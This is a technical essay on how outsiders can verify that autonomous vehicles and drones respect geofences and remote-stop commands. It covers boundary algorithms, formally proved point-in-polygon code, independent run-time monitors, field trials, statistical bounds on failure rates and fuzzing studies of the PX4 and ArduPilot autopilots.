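# Verifying Geofences and Remote Stops on Autonomous Vehicles

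## How geofences and remote stops work, and what there is to verify

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, drone or other machine that travels without a person steering it from moment to moment. Authorities often permit such vehicles only if they stay within a certain area and someone can stop them from a distance. A *geofence* is a geographic boundary, stored as data, that a vehicle should stay inside or outside. A *remote stop* is a command sent from a distance that halts, lands or disables the vehicle.

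Neither limit is visible from outside the vehicle. A driverless taxi that stays in its service area all day looks the same whether a geofence kept it there or no passenger asked to go beyond it. Regulators, police forces, insurers and foreign governments have reasons to want to know which it was, but they neither built the vehicle nor run it. The NASA paper *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues) describes a failure during a test in August 2010, when an unmanned MQ-8 Fire Scout helicopter stopped responding to commands and entered the protected airspace around Washington.

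### One geofence decision, from map to motor

*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, divides geofencing into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations, and act to avoid them. For example, a drone surveying a field could have the field's edge as its geofence.

Someone first has to draw the boundary. *Geofence*, a manual page for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes how the operator draws circles and polygons on a map at the ground station, marks each as an area to stay in or keep out of, and uploads them to the drone. Everything the geofence does afterwards depends on those coordinates. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, point out that a fence drawn larger than a restricted site keeps drones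 out of neighboring areas where they are allowed to fly, while one drawn too small lets them into the site.

In flight, the drone needs to estimate its own position. It usually does this with satellite positioning (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, often together with inertial sensors that measure the vehicle's own motion. The estimate can be wrong by accident. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) shows the track of a reconnaissance drone that crossed its fence several times, and gives a poor position estimate as a possible reason. Such estimates can arise when signals reflect off surfaces or too few satellites are in range. The estimate can also be wrong because of *spoofing*, in which someone feeds the receiver false positioning signals, so that the fence software calculates correctly from a wrong position.

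The boundary check uses simple geometry. A drone is inside a circular fence if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. For a polygon, the computer extends a ray from the drone's position and counts the edges it crosses. If the count is odd, the drone is inside. Vagal and colleagues found that a drone costing under $500 took about 0.27 seconds to detect a violation. At 15 metres per second, it would travel about four metres in that time.

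A check that fires at the line is therefore too late, so a careful design adds buffers. Dill and colleagues built a prototype called Safeguard with three nested boundaries. The drone must never cross the outermost, called the hard boundary. The terminate boundary lies inside it by a distance ε, the furthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary is further inside, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by ρ, a factor greater than 1 that the operator can tune. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a drone in level flight at speed v and height h travels ε = v√(2h/g) before it hits the ground, which is about 68 metres at 15 metres per second and a height of 100 metres. With ρ = 1.5, the warning would come at about 102 metres. Both distances grow as the drone speeds up or climbs, so it may turn back at a different spot in each test.

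Ordinary autopilots do less. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes a setting for how many successive readings outside the fence count as a breach. A high number filters out stray readings but lets the drone fly further past the fence before it reacts. The manual also describes an option to act on a predicted breach, but marks it as experimental. Without that option, the drone reacts only after it has crossed the fence.

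The last step is actuation, when the decision reaches the motors (or, in a car, the brakes). PX4 can be set to respond to a breach by doing nothing, issuing a warning, hovering, returning, landing or terminating the flight. Because termination is dangerous, a separate setting disables it by default. If an operator selects "terminate" without changing that setting, the configuration screen will show termination as the response, but a breach will not shut the drone down.

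Most commercial drone fences share their sensors, processor and operating system with the autopilot, and Dill and colleagues object that if the autopilot fails, the fence fails too. Safeguard has its own positioning equipment and runs separately from the autopilot. It is a *run-time monitor*, a small, separate component that watches the main controller and overrides it when the vehicle is about to break a limit.

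### Different fences leave different things to check

A keep-in fence confines the vehicle to one area, and a keep-out fence bars it from another. Safeguard accepts a single keep-in region with any number of keep-out regions inside it. A keep-in fence is probably easier to check, since there is only one shape to compare with the permit. A keep-out fence blocks only the places on its list, and a missing entry causes no error message.

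For road vehicles, the keep-in fence is usually part of the *operational design domain* (ODD), the places and conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, requires a company that wants to test driverless cars to declare this domain, including any geofencing by location or road type, and the weather and traffic its cars cannot handle. The company must also state how the car will safely leave autonomous mode if it meets conditions outside the domain.

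Some geofences are permanent, such as those around airports, while others last for hours, such as those around fires. A temporary geofence has to reach the vehicle in time to be useful, so its delivery must also be verified. In California, an official can use an *emergency geofencing message* to name an area that a driverless fleet must leave or avoid. The manufacturer must issue that direction to its fleet within two minutes of receiving the message. Since July 2026, manufacturers of lighter vehicles have had to certify compliance with this requirement in their driverless permit applications.

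Geofences also differ in how strictly they enforce a boundary. Some only show a warning on the operator's screen, while others block take-off or take over the controls. The phrase "equipped with geofencing" on a specification sheet can mean either.

A geofence can be enforced in the vehicle, in the operator's servers, or by whoever controls the radio traffic. A fence inside the vehicle works without a radio link, though its map may be out of date. A fence in the operator's servers limits where the company sends its vehicles, so an inspector who took one of the cars apart might find no boundary in it. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) proposes a base station that slows and lowers a drone as it nears a restricted zone, then jams its radio signals if it enters. Inspecting only the drone would miss much of the evidence, which is on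 the ground.

### One remote stop, from sender to standstill

A remote stop starts with someone authorized to send it. In California this is often a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who advises the car from a distance without driving it. The California DMV requires the assistant to be able to immobilize the car and to bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. A police officer who wants the car stopped can call a dedicated line, which the company must answer within 30 seconds. Unless the car has an override the officer can operate on the spot, the officer's order takes effect only when the company's staff act on it.

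The command then travels over a radio link. California requires applicants to certify that they monitor this link continuously and have a redundant network. The link may belong to a third party rather than the operator or manufacturer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058* (European Commission, 2020), which sets product rules for drones, defines a term for a command-and-control link supplied by a third party. The vehicle's computer must establish that the command comes from an authorised sender and turn it into braking or descent.

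A car that cannot or should not continue should fall back to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. The California DMV also asks manufacturers how the car comes to a controlled stop if its driving system has failed too badly to reach that state.

A stop command can't reach a vehicle that has lost its link, so the vehicle needs a rule for what to do when that happens. In PX4, a drone that loses its manual controller continues with the last instruction until a timer runs out. It then hovers or circles for a set delay, in case the controller reconnects, before it returns, lands or does whatever else the operator chose. The operator can also choose "disabled", or exempt automatic missions, so that losing the controller changes nothing. A draft rule from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, would require a reliable and predictable way to recover the link or to end the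 flight with less harm to others. For drones under 250 grams, the European Commission's regulation requires the manufacturer's instructions to describe what happens when the link is lost.

Every setting for how the vehicle responds to a lost link involves a trade-off. If the vehicle halts whenever the link drops, anyone with a jammer can halt it, but if it keeps driving, they can block a remote stop.

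"Stop" also covers several different outcomes. A hovering drone can resume its flight immediately. A returning drone keeps flying, possibly over people, until it gets home. Landing ends the flight wherever the drone is. PX4's kill switch cuts the motors and lets the drone fall, though the motors restart if the operator reverses the switch within five seconds. ArduPilot is another open-source autopilot, and its *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* warns that flight termination is irreversible once it begins. A second microcontroller also triggers termination if the main one stops responding. None of these outcomes necessarily disables the drone permanently. A car has fewer options, and some are worse than others. The California DMV uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for a stop in an active traffic lane that leaves the car waiting for retrieval or a human driver. Even a remote stop that works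 as intended can leave a car blocking a fire engine.

### Four claims

When a company states that its vehicles respect a geofence or a remote stop, it is making up to four separate claims:

1. The limit is present, in the vehicle or in the system that directs it.
2. It works: when the vehicle reaches the boundary, or the command arrives, the right thing happens.
3. The deployed vehicle still matches the one that somebody checked. An *over-the-air update*, a change to the software by radio link, can make this false overnight, and so can a changed setting.
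4. The vehicle obeyed the limit on a given journey.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. A vehicle with no fence may stay within the limit for months by luck, and a fence that works may be switched off. ArduPilot's *Fences* explains how to assign a switch on the radio controller that disables every fence on the vehicle, and describes a ground-station message that does the same.

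A collision near Staten Island on 21 September 2017 shows how one claim about a geofence can be true while another is false. A DJI Phantom 4 drone struck a US Army Black Hawk helicopter, which landed safely. A temporary restriction for the United Nations General Assembly banned drones from the area. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, DJI's app had a function that warned of such restrictions and limited flight inside them by default. In August, however, the function had begun failing to unlock for some users. After many complaints, the company disabled it until October and did not tell its customers. The pilot, who relied on the app, saw no warning.

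So the function existed, and its known fault was that it sometimes blocked people who had permission to fly. A tester who had seen it work earlier that year would have truthfully reported that it worked, but the report would have been out of date by September. The third claim failed, so the fourth did too. The NTSB found no relevant mechanical or software problem with the drone, which "operated as expected at all times". It blamed the pilot for flying the drone beyond his line of sight.

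Switching the function back on might not have prevented the flight. DJI described the system as advisory only, and the pilot's tablet had no cellular connection, so the restriction would have loaded only if he had gone online beforehand while it was in force.

### Who might want the limit to fail

How far to trust a piece of evidence depends on who might have wanted the limit to fail, and on what that party controls.

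The operator is the obvious party to suspect of bypassing a geofence, because a forbidden route may be shorter or offer a better view, and the operator controls the switches, the settings and often the flight log. After the Staten Island collision, the pilot supplied his own log. It was persuasive largely because its last position matched the helicopter's recorder and air traffic control radar, neither of which he could have edited. Records that go straight to the manufacturer are also useful against a dishonest operator.

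They are much less useful if the manufacturer has something to hide. The manufacturer writes the software, issues the updates and, in many regimes, also vouches for the result. California's permits rely on the manufacturer's certifications, and under the Commission's regulation the manufacturer assesses its own drone's conformity. Its motive may be benign, as when DJI disabled its function partly so that authorised users could continue firefighting and disaster recovery. But *remote attestation*, a signed report from protected hardware stating which software a device has loaded, would not have protected against this, since it can show only that the vehicle runs what its maker released. Independent trials and outside observation are still useful. With robotaxis, the manufacturer and the operator are often the same company, which removes the check that each might provide on the other.

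An intruder presents a different problem, because the operator and the manufacturer may both be honest and still be misled. Xu (2018) names hijacking and signal spoofing as the threats in *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System*, a thesis on a drone fence that uses onboard GNSS and inertial sensors. If spoofing succeeds, the vehicle's log will show a journey inside the fence even if the vehicle left it. To detect this, an investigator needs a position from a source other than the vehicle's own receiver, such as radar or a roadside camera. Every remote stop is also another target, because intruders may want to trigger it when it shouldn't fire.

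Compliance is hardest to verify when the potential violator is a state. A state may want its military vehicles to cross a boundary it has promised to respect, or it may pressure a domestic manufacturer to build in an exception. It can also control the certifying authority, the inspectors and the mobile network, so a domestic certificate that would satisfy an insurer gives a rival government little assurance. The rival must rely on its own sensors and on whatever hardware the state lets it examine.

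## Proofs about the software that checks the boundary

A mathematical proof can support the claim that all or part of a geofence works. The boundary check is a short geometric calculation with one right answer for every position, so a mathematician can try to prove that the software always gives that answer. Testing can't establish this because two coordinates in the usual 64-bit format have far too many possible values to try them all, so testers have to infer most results from a sample.

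### Inside or outside

The ray method counts the edges that a ray from the drone crosses. Galetzka and Glauner (2012) warn that programmers easily make mistakes in point-in-polygon checks like this one because there are so many special cases. For example, the ray may pass exactly through a corner where two edges meet, and the code needs a rule for how many crossings to count.

PolyCARP, NASA's open-source library of polygon algorithms, checks whether a drone is inside a fence using the *winding number*, which is the number of times the fence goes around the drone. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, 2019) describes the calculation. The code divides the map into four quadrants centred on the drone, then follows the fence from corner to corner. An edge that stays within one quadrant scores 0. An edge that passes into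 a neighbouring quadrant scores +1 if it runs anticlockwise around the drone and −1 if it runs clockwise. If an edge runs to the opposite quadrant, the code finds its direction from the sign of a determinant calculated from the coordinates, and scores it +2 or −2. The drone is outside the fence if the total is 0.

Suppose the fence is a square with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 10), and the drone is at (4, 4). Each side passes anticlockwise into the next quadrant and scores +1, so the total is 4 and the drone is inside. If the drone moves to (14, 4), the whole square is to its left. The right side scores −1, the left side +1, and the top and bottom 0. The total is 0, so the drone is outside.

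### How rounding changes the answer

Computers round most fractions because they store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The rounding is usually harmless, but the winding-number code repeatedly tests whether a number is positive or negative. If the number is close to zero, a rounding error can flip its sign and make the program take the wrong branch.

Moscato and colleagues give an example with an edge from (1, 1) to (3, 2). When the drone is at about (2.0000000000000002, 1.5), just outside the fence, exact arithmetic gives a total of 0. The computer gets 4 and reports that the drone is inside.

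An error that small hardly matters by itself, since no satellite receiver can measure position so finely. Their other example is more worrying because the drone is well clear of the edge. With the drone at x = 4 and y very slightly above 1, the same edge should score −1, but the computer scores it 0. In principle, such an error could make the total wrong for a drone far outside its fence. Moscato and colleagues mention a conjecture that these errors cancel out when the drone is far from every edge, but they knew of no proof. PolyCARP's existing protection, a buffer around the fence, would be enough only if the conjecture is true.

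The remedy is for the program to give a warning when rounding error could change the result of a test. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to rewrite code automatically to do this. Where the original code tests whether a number x is at least 0, the rewritten code tests whether x is at least e, an upper limit on the rounding error. It treats x as negative only if x is below −e, and gives a warning for anything in between.

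Moscato and colleagues extended this method and used it to generate a version of the winding-number program in the C programming language. They then proved that whenever this version returns "inside" or "outside", exact arithmetic would give the same result. They checked the proof with PVS, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. For coordinates between −1000 and 1000, the error in subtracting one from another is at most about 3.6 × 10⁻¹², which is smaller than an atom if the units are metres.

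Titolo and colleagues tested their rewritten code on random points in a square around a fence, and it gave the same results as the original. For points very close to an edge, it always returned a warning, and up to about half of these warnings were false. The false warnings seem a minor drawback, because a drone will rarely be so close to an edge, and a cautious designer can treat every warning as a breach.

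The C version also closes a gap in how NASA built PolyCARP. *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, describes comparing the outputs of the algorithms' formal specification with those of the working code. Such a test can find mistakes, but it covers only the inputs someone chose.

This evidence appeals to outsiders because it doesn't depend on trusting whoever produced it. NASA's *PolyCARP* page has the software and its formal models available for download, so a sufficiently skilled skeptic can rerun the proofs. They would still have to trust PVS and two other tools, one that calculates the rounding limits and one that analyses the C code. They would also have to accept Moscato and colleagues' assumption that a winding number of 0 means "outside". Moscato and colleagues have shown only that their algorithm agrees with another point-in-polygon algorithm. They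 say that proving the assumption from a definition of "inside" that doesn't rely on an algorithm might require formalising the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed loop that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. I would be surprised if this assumption ever caused a geofence to fail.

### Where the edge runs

A fence usually reaches the vehicle as a list of corners in latitude and longitude. The software first has to project these corners onto a flat plane, where the geometry above applies, and join them with straight lines. On the curved earth, those lines differ slightly from the shortest paths between the corners, so the same list can describe different fences depending on how the corners are joined.

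Neeley and Narkawicz (2017), in *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges*, proved limits on the size of the disagreement for the projection that Safeguard uses. It is at most 0.0001 metres if the corners are within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of the projection's centre. At 15 nautical miles the limit is 0.11 metres, and at 100 it is 30.5 metres. If no edge is longer than 15 nautical miles, the limit at 100 falls to 0.44 metres. These proofs treat the earth as a perfect sphere, and the paper gives numerical estimates for the flattened shape that GPS uses.

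A drone surveying a field can ignore this, but a fence around a large region needs short edges or a stated rule for joining the corners. Otherwise, the software could be proved correct for a slightly different fence from the one in the permit.

### A separate box that can end the flight

Because NASA's Safeguard runs separately from the autopilot, it needs its own way to act. Young, Dill and colleagues describe its two output lines in *SAFEGUARD Progress and Test Results for A Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net*. The warning line usually runs to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone around. The terminate line runs to a separate mechanism that might cut power to the motors or open a parachute, so a failed autopilot can't block it. Safeguard generates both signals on board, so unlike a remote stop, they need no radio link to the ground.

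The Safeguard prototype's own positioning equipment uses both satellites and Locata, a commercial system that finds its position from small transmitters on the ground. This probably also makes spoofing harder, since an attacker would have to fake two kinds of signal. But somebody has to install the transmitters, which is easier at a test site than across a city.

Young and colleagues used PVS to verify the algorithms that detect and predict violations, and found awkward polygon shapes that the software had to handle. Safeguard runs both the ray and winding number methods. The team also ran many randomised simulations, because every real termination risks destroying a drone.

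The team then flew Safeguard at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. In one series of flights, Safeguard was aboard but had no control over the drone, which repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular keep-in area. The team found no false alarms and no missed detections. They don't give the number of flights or crossings, so it is hard to say how low an error rate this demonstrates.

In another series, an eight-rotor drone flew a route of about 200 metres along a street and into a keep-out zone above a junction, at a speed of 8 metres per second and a height of 30 metres. Safeguard issued a warning, and the drone stopped and backed away. It approached twice more at lower speeds and got closer each time before the warning came, as designed. The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone kept going after the warning. Safeguard sent the terminate signal, and the drone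 landed without entering the zone.

In that test the terminate signal triggered a landing, to avoid damaging the drone. By the formula given earlier for a falling drone, it would travel about 20 metres if it lost power at that speed and height. The flight didn't test whether a 20-metre buffer would be enough. NASA has also tested the power cut itself, which it calls "a bit risky". Young and colleagues list wind as an unsolved problem, and suggest assuming the worst winds in the forecast or forbidding take-off above a certain wind speed.

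Weight may limit who uses such a device. The team estimated that a rugged version would weigh 8 ounces (about 230 grams), nearly as much as an entire drone in the under-250-gram category.

### How wide the buffer has to be

Safeguard's buffer allows for a drone that falls. For a vehicle that brakes, the minimum buffer is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) + position error

The vehicle travels speed × delay before the brakes act, and speed² / (2 × deceleration) while they stop it. The position error is added because the vehicle may be closer to the line than it calculates. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the buffer is 15 + 22.5 + 5 = 42.5 metres. At 30 metres per second it is 30 + 90 + 5 = 125 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

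The result is only as accurate as its inputs. The vehicle needs a 57.5-metre buffer if the delay is 2 seconds, if a wet road cuts the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, or if the position is wrong by 20 metres. Any one of these could put a vehicle with a 42.5-metre buffer 15 metres over the line, even if its boundary software works perfectly.

An outsider such as a regulator can check this easily by asking the operator for the four inputs and for the distance from the line at which the vehicle starts to respond. If that distance is 30 metres at the speed and braking in the example, the fence is unreliable, however good the proof of its software.

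### What the proof assumes

A proof about a boundary check covers every input that fits its model, including positions that no tester would think to try. For PolyCARP's C program, this means any polygon whose edges don't cross and any position within the stated range of coordinates. The proof holds only if its assumptions do, and an inspector needs separate evidence for those.

One condition is that the position the software receives is correct. The proof shows only that the software classifies that point correctly, not that the drone is there. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) discusses drones that navigate by matching photographs of the ground to stored images. Such a drone may calculate that it is equally likely to be in two places far apart. The paper's monitor uses the most likely position. If that position is wrong, the software will check the wrong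 point against the boundary, even if it has no errors.

The map also has to be correct and current. Young and colleagues apply aviation data standards that cover issues such as accuracy, timeliness and corruption. But in their prototype the operator loads the boundary, so an operator who wanted to fly further could load a larger polygon without invalidating any theorem about the software.

The actuators and the connections to them have to work. A correct terminate signal does nothing if someone has unplugged the terminate line, or if a setting like the one in PX4 disables termination.

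Finally, the vehicle has to run the code that was proved. The proof by Moscato and colleagues is about a particular C program, so it applies to the software on a drone only if the compiler translates that program correctly. A manufacturer could also copy the algorithm, change a few lines to make it faster and still advertise a "formally verified" geofence. To rule this out, an inspector needs a way to check which software the vehicle has loaded, such as remote attestation.

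### Is a small monitor enough?

These proofs cover a few dozen lines of geometry, while the software that drives an autonomous car may include neural networks that nobody knows how to verify in the same way. Advocates of run-time monitors argue that inspectors don't need to verify those networks if a small monitor can always override the driving system at the boundary. They can check the monitor and treat the rest as untrusted. Young and colleagues make this case for Safeguard, which they describe as a very simple system that constrains a more complex one.

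The argument is good for geofences because whether a vehicle is inside a polygon doesn't depend on how it chose its route, so the monitor doesn't have to account for the driving system's reasoning. Duracz and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for drones that learn to fly from data, in which the monitor switches to a safe controller when it predicts that the learned one will enter a no-fly zone. The US Air Force has flown a related system called TACE, a "watchdog" from Johns Hopkins University that monitors the commands an AI computer sends to a drone's autopilot. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System* describes three days of TACE tests.

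But monitors tend to become more complex. Duracz and colleagues' monitor predicts a range of possible paths, which takes considerable computing power and can produce false alarms. An operator who gets too many false alarms has a reason to loosen the monitor or switch it off. The monitor in more recent NASA flight tests (Ancel, 2024) is still independent of the autopilot, but adds real-time risk assessment and a choice of emergency responses. These additions may well make flights safer, but each gives an inspector more to check.

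The argument also depends on having a safe way to stop. A drone over an empty field can land or even fall, and a monitor that tracks only its position, speed and height can trigger either. A car at the edge of its permitted area may have a lorry close behind it or be halfway across a railway line. To stop safely there, it has to perceive the road using its large, partly learned software. The monitor was supposed to remove the need to trust that software. A designer can avoid some of these cases by drawing the fence so that every approach to it has somewhere safe to pull over. An inspector should then check the roads near the boundary as well as the code.

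## Trials under controlled conditions

In a trial, testers drive or fly the vehicle toward its boundary, or send it a stop command, and measure what happens. This tests the vehicle's actual positioning, map and brakes, whereas a proof about the boundary software assumes that the position is correct, the map is current and the brakes work. A passed trial is evidence that the geofence or remote stop works in the whole vehicle, though only in the conditions tested.

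### Approaching the boundary

Testers first need to know where the vehicle is without relying on its own receiver. They can use a separate survey-grade receiver or a camera aimed along the geofence boundary.

They should then vary the speed and angle of the approach. The car in the earlier buffer example needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If it approaches the line head-on, stopping uses 37.5 metres of the buffer, but at 30 degrees to the line it uses only half that. Fast head-on approaches therefore test the buffer hardest. Shallow approaches are a better test of the position readings, because the vehicle spends longer near the line and small errors can move its estimated position back and forth across it. An autopilot that waits for several successive readings outside the fence, as PX4 can, may then react late or not at all.

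Narrow gaps between geofenced zones need separate test runs. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone running PX4 in a corridor between two no-fly zones. If wind or momentum pushed the drone into one zone, the software backed it out and into the other, then reversed it again. The drone could stay stuck this way until an operator took over.

Testers also need to change the map during a journey. PX4 checks a planned route against the fence when the operator uploads the route. Liang and colleagues found that if the operator later adds a no-fly zone across that route, PX4 accepts the zone but doesn't reliably recheck the route, so the drone can fly into it. Testers who load the fence only before departure would miss this fault, which matters most for temporary fences. It is also useful to leave an expired map in the vehicle and check whether the vehicle still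 sets off.

To check how a geofence handles degraded positioning, testers can reduce the number of satellites in view or add errors to the position in a simulator. A well-designed system will widen the geofence's buffer or stop the vehicle when its position becomes too uncertain. Researchers have defeated geofences by deceiving receivers and by altering software, so a geofence that copes with poor reception may still fail against a deliberate attack.

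The number of possible tests grows quickly as these conditions are combined. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone that reached a geofence that had no response set, switched to a more manual flight mode, climbed rapidly and flew north. The pilot had accidentally left the throttle just above neutral. The researchers combined flight modes, throttle positions, wind and fence settings to explore variations on this incident, and got about 160,000 possible tests. A field trial can cover only a small selection of them, and an outsider should ask who made that selection.

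### Timing a stop

The most important measurement for a remote stop is the time between sending the command and the vehicle coming to a standstill. Testers should also record when the vehicle receives the command and when it starts to slow, because a delayed signal and weak brakes need different repairs. They should report the slowest run as well as the average, since a good average can hide one run in which the vehicle took ten seconds to stop.

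Testers need to watch the vehicle itself, because the operator's screen may be wrong. In one fault that Liang and colleagues found in PX4, the drone acknowledges a pause command and its mode changes to "hold", but it keeps flying towards its next waypoint. A tester who counted the mode change as a stop would wrongly record a success.

Whether a command works can also depend on when it is sent. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, simulated a pilot trying to take control of a drone during take-off. When the pilot switched modes within the first second, the switch failed in all 20 runs. Between one and five seconds, it failed in 65% of runs, and between five and ten seconds it never failed. The drone takes off in one mode before changing to another, and the pilot's switch worked only after that change, which the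 developers hadn't known. A trial that sent the command only in steady flight would have found no failures.

Finally, testers should cut the radio link both before and just after the command, and time how long the vehicle takes to begin its fallback. At least one outage should last long enough for every timer to run out.

### Trials on real aircraft

*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) describes a pilot flying a racing drone at a virtual barrier at 104 km/h. The drone began braking 15 metres from the barrier and tilted to nearly 90 degrees. Stopping in that distance would require a deceleration of about 28 metres per second squared, compared with 5 for the car. In another run, to mimic a lost radio link, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres and let the drone fall. The researchers report that the software kept the drone within its limits every time it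 intervened.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a similar system on a modified F-16 fighter. The software predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it blends the pilot's commands with that manoeuvre, and at the limit it can override the pilot. The team flew 14 scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and location. The pilot tried to break the limits, and the aircraft stayed within them every time. This is better evidence than a flight with a cooperative pilot, but the system's developers reported the results themselves, and only some of the 14 scenarios involved a geofence.

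NASA's Safeguard flights, like these two trials, tested a fence on board the aircraft. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* reports an experiment in which a ground radio station enforced the fence. The team fitted a small quadrotor with a satellite receiver that sent the drone's position to the station, and tested whether the station's jammer could cut the link between the drone and its controller. They ran 20 trials and report "95% disconnection accuracy" within 50 metres.

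The jammer was off in the one trial without a disconnection. That trial checked that nothing happens without jamming, so it shouldn't count against the success rate, which leaves 19 disconnections in 19 attempts. However, the paper lists only five of the 20 trials individually. The jammer was on in four of those five, and in three of the four the drone was on the ground. In the fourth, the drone was in the air 50 metres away, and it landed.

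The experiment supports the claim that this jammer can cut this drone's control link at short range, but it is weak evidence that a ground station can keep drones out of an area. A drone on an automatic mission might continue without its controller. The team describes the enforcement as independent of the drone, yet the station gets the drone's position from a receiver they put on board, which an intruder wouldn't carry.

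The team gives the delay as 1,033 milliseconds, of which about 1,000 came from a receiver that updated its position once a second. A faster receiver would remove most of this. The figure combines four delays, ending when the station has evaluated the position, and leaves out the time the drone takes to respond and stop. At 15 metres per second, the drone would travel more than 15 metres before the station reacted.

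The paper's speed-control law lowers the commanded speed in proportion to the distance left, from full speed at 1 km to zero at the boundary. The team proves that the commanded speed reaches zero there, but this follows directly from the formula. They tested the law only in simulation, so they haven't shown that a real drone, which has momentum and is affected by wind, would slow down in time.

### How many trials are enough

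Suppose a geofence fails with probability p on each approach, independently of the others. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a note for surgeons, recommends this formula when n is above 30. After 100 approaches without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3%.

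For smaller samples, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives about 15% for the 19 jamming trials. If all 14 F-16 scenarios had tested the same thing, their bound would be about 19%.

To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle breaks its limit less than once in 10,000 hours, testers need about 30,000 hours without a failure. That is nearly three and a half years for one vehicle running day and night, or 300 hours for each vehicle in a fleet of 100. If one failure occurs, testers need about 47,000 hours in total.

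When testing a geofence, counting approaches to the boundary is more informative than counting hours, and often faster. A drone could spend 30,000 hours in the middle of a field without ever testing its fence. If vehicles in use reach their boundary once every 10 hours, a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours equals one failure in 1,000 approaches. Testers could show that with 3,000 successful approaches, which would take 250 hours at five minutes each.

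This shortcut works only if the test approaches resemble those in actual use. If testers repeat the same run 3,000 times on a dry afternoon, they learn little about other conditions. Strictly speaking, a software update also restarts the count, unless the testers have good reason to think it didn't change the relevant code.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to relying on such bounds. They argue that analysts should include what they already know about the risk, and that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire. Their argument has some force here, because testers who have checked a proof of the boundary software already know something about the risk. But much of the prior information about a vehicle comes from its manufacturer. An outsider who distrusts the manufacturer will probably prefer the 3/n rule, which needs only the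 trial results and the assumption that the trials are independent.

### Searching for failures

Ordinary trials need many runs to reveal a rare fault, so researchers also look for faults deliberately. In *fuzzing*, a program feeds large numbers of varied inputs to the vehicle's software, usually in a simulator, and flags any run that goes wrong.

PGFuzz (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) is an influential early program for testing drone autopilots. The team wrote 56 safety rules, mostly from the autopilots' documentation, as logical formulas. One rule for the ArduPilot autopilot allows a parachute to open only above a minimum height and when the drone isn't climbing. For each rule, PGFuzz calculates a score that is positive while the drone obeys the rule and negative once the drone breaks it. The program changes commands, settings and weather, and reuses the changes that bring the drone closer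 to a violation. In the parachute example, it raised the throttle and kept trying the release command until the parachute opened during a climb.

In 48 hours, PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown bugs in the autopilots ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. For instance, PX4 failed to start its fallback for lost satellite positioning in some flight modes. Only 31 of the bugs were logic errors. The other 125 arose because the software accepted settings it should have rejected.

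In *ADGFUZZ*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) targeted errors in the software's calculations, including ones that no documented rule covers. They found 87 bugs, 79 of which PGFuzz had missed. An old ArduPilot error partly inspired their work. The software tracked an imaginary point moving along the route and treated a waypoint as reached when that point got there, even though in a strong wind the drone could still be hundreds of metres away.

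Chambers and colleagues tested commands that arrive at awkward moments. They ran 1,080 simulated geofence tests on a PX4-based search-and-rescue system their own group had developed, and 11 failed. In one type of failure, a drone returning after a breach ignored the pilot's attempt to take over until it had landed. A tester who picked 100 of those tests at random would have had roughly a one in three chance of seeing no failures.

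The tests confirmed eight kinds of fault. The system's developers had found only one of these in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The one they found was that the drone ignored a land command while hovering. A system fairly described as "extensively tested" can therefore still have several kinds of undetected fault.

Liang and colleagues used a language model to search selected parts of the PX4 and ArduPilot code for faults, and it flagged 428 possible errors. They dropped 235 that a simulator couldn't confirm without specific hardware. For the rest, a model wrote tests and ran them in the simulator, and another model judged the logs. Human experts reviewed the results and confirmed 105 distinct faults. Some were simple, such as accepting a circular fence with a negative radius. Others required a particular sequence of events. For example, if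 an operator moved the drone's "home" position into a no-fly zone during a flight, PX4 could later fly the drone there when told to return home.

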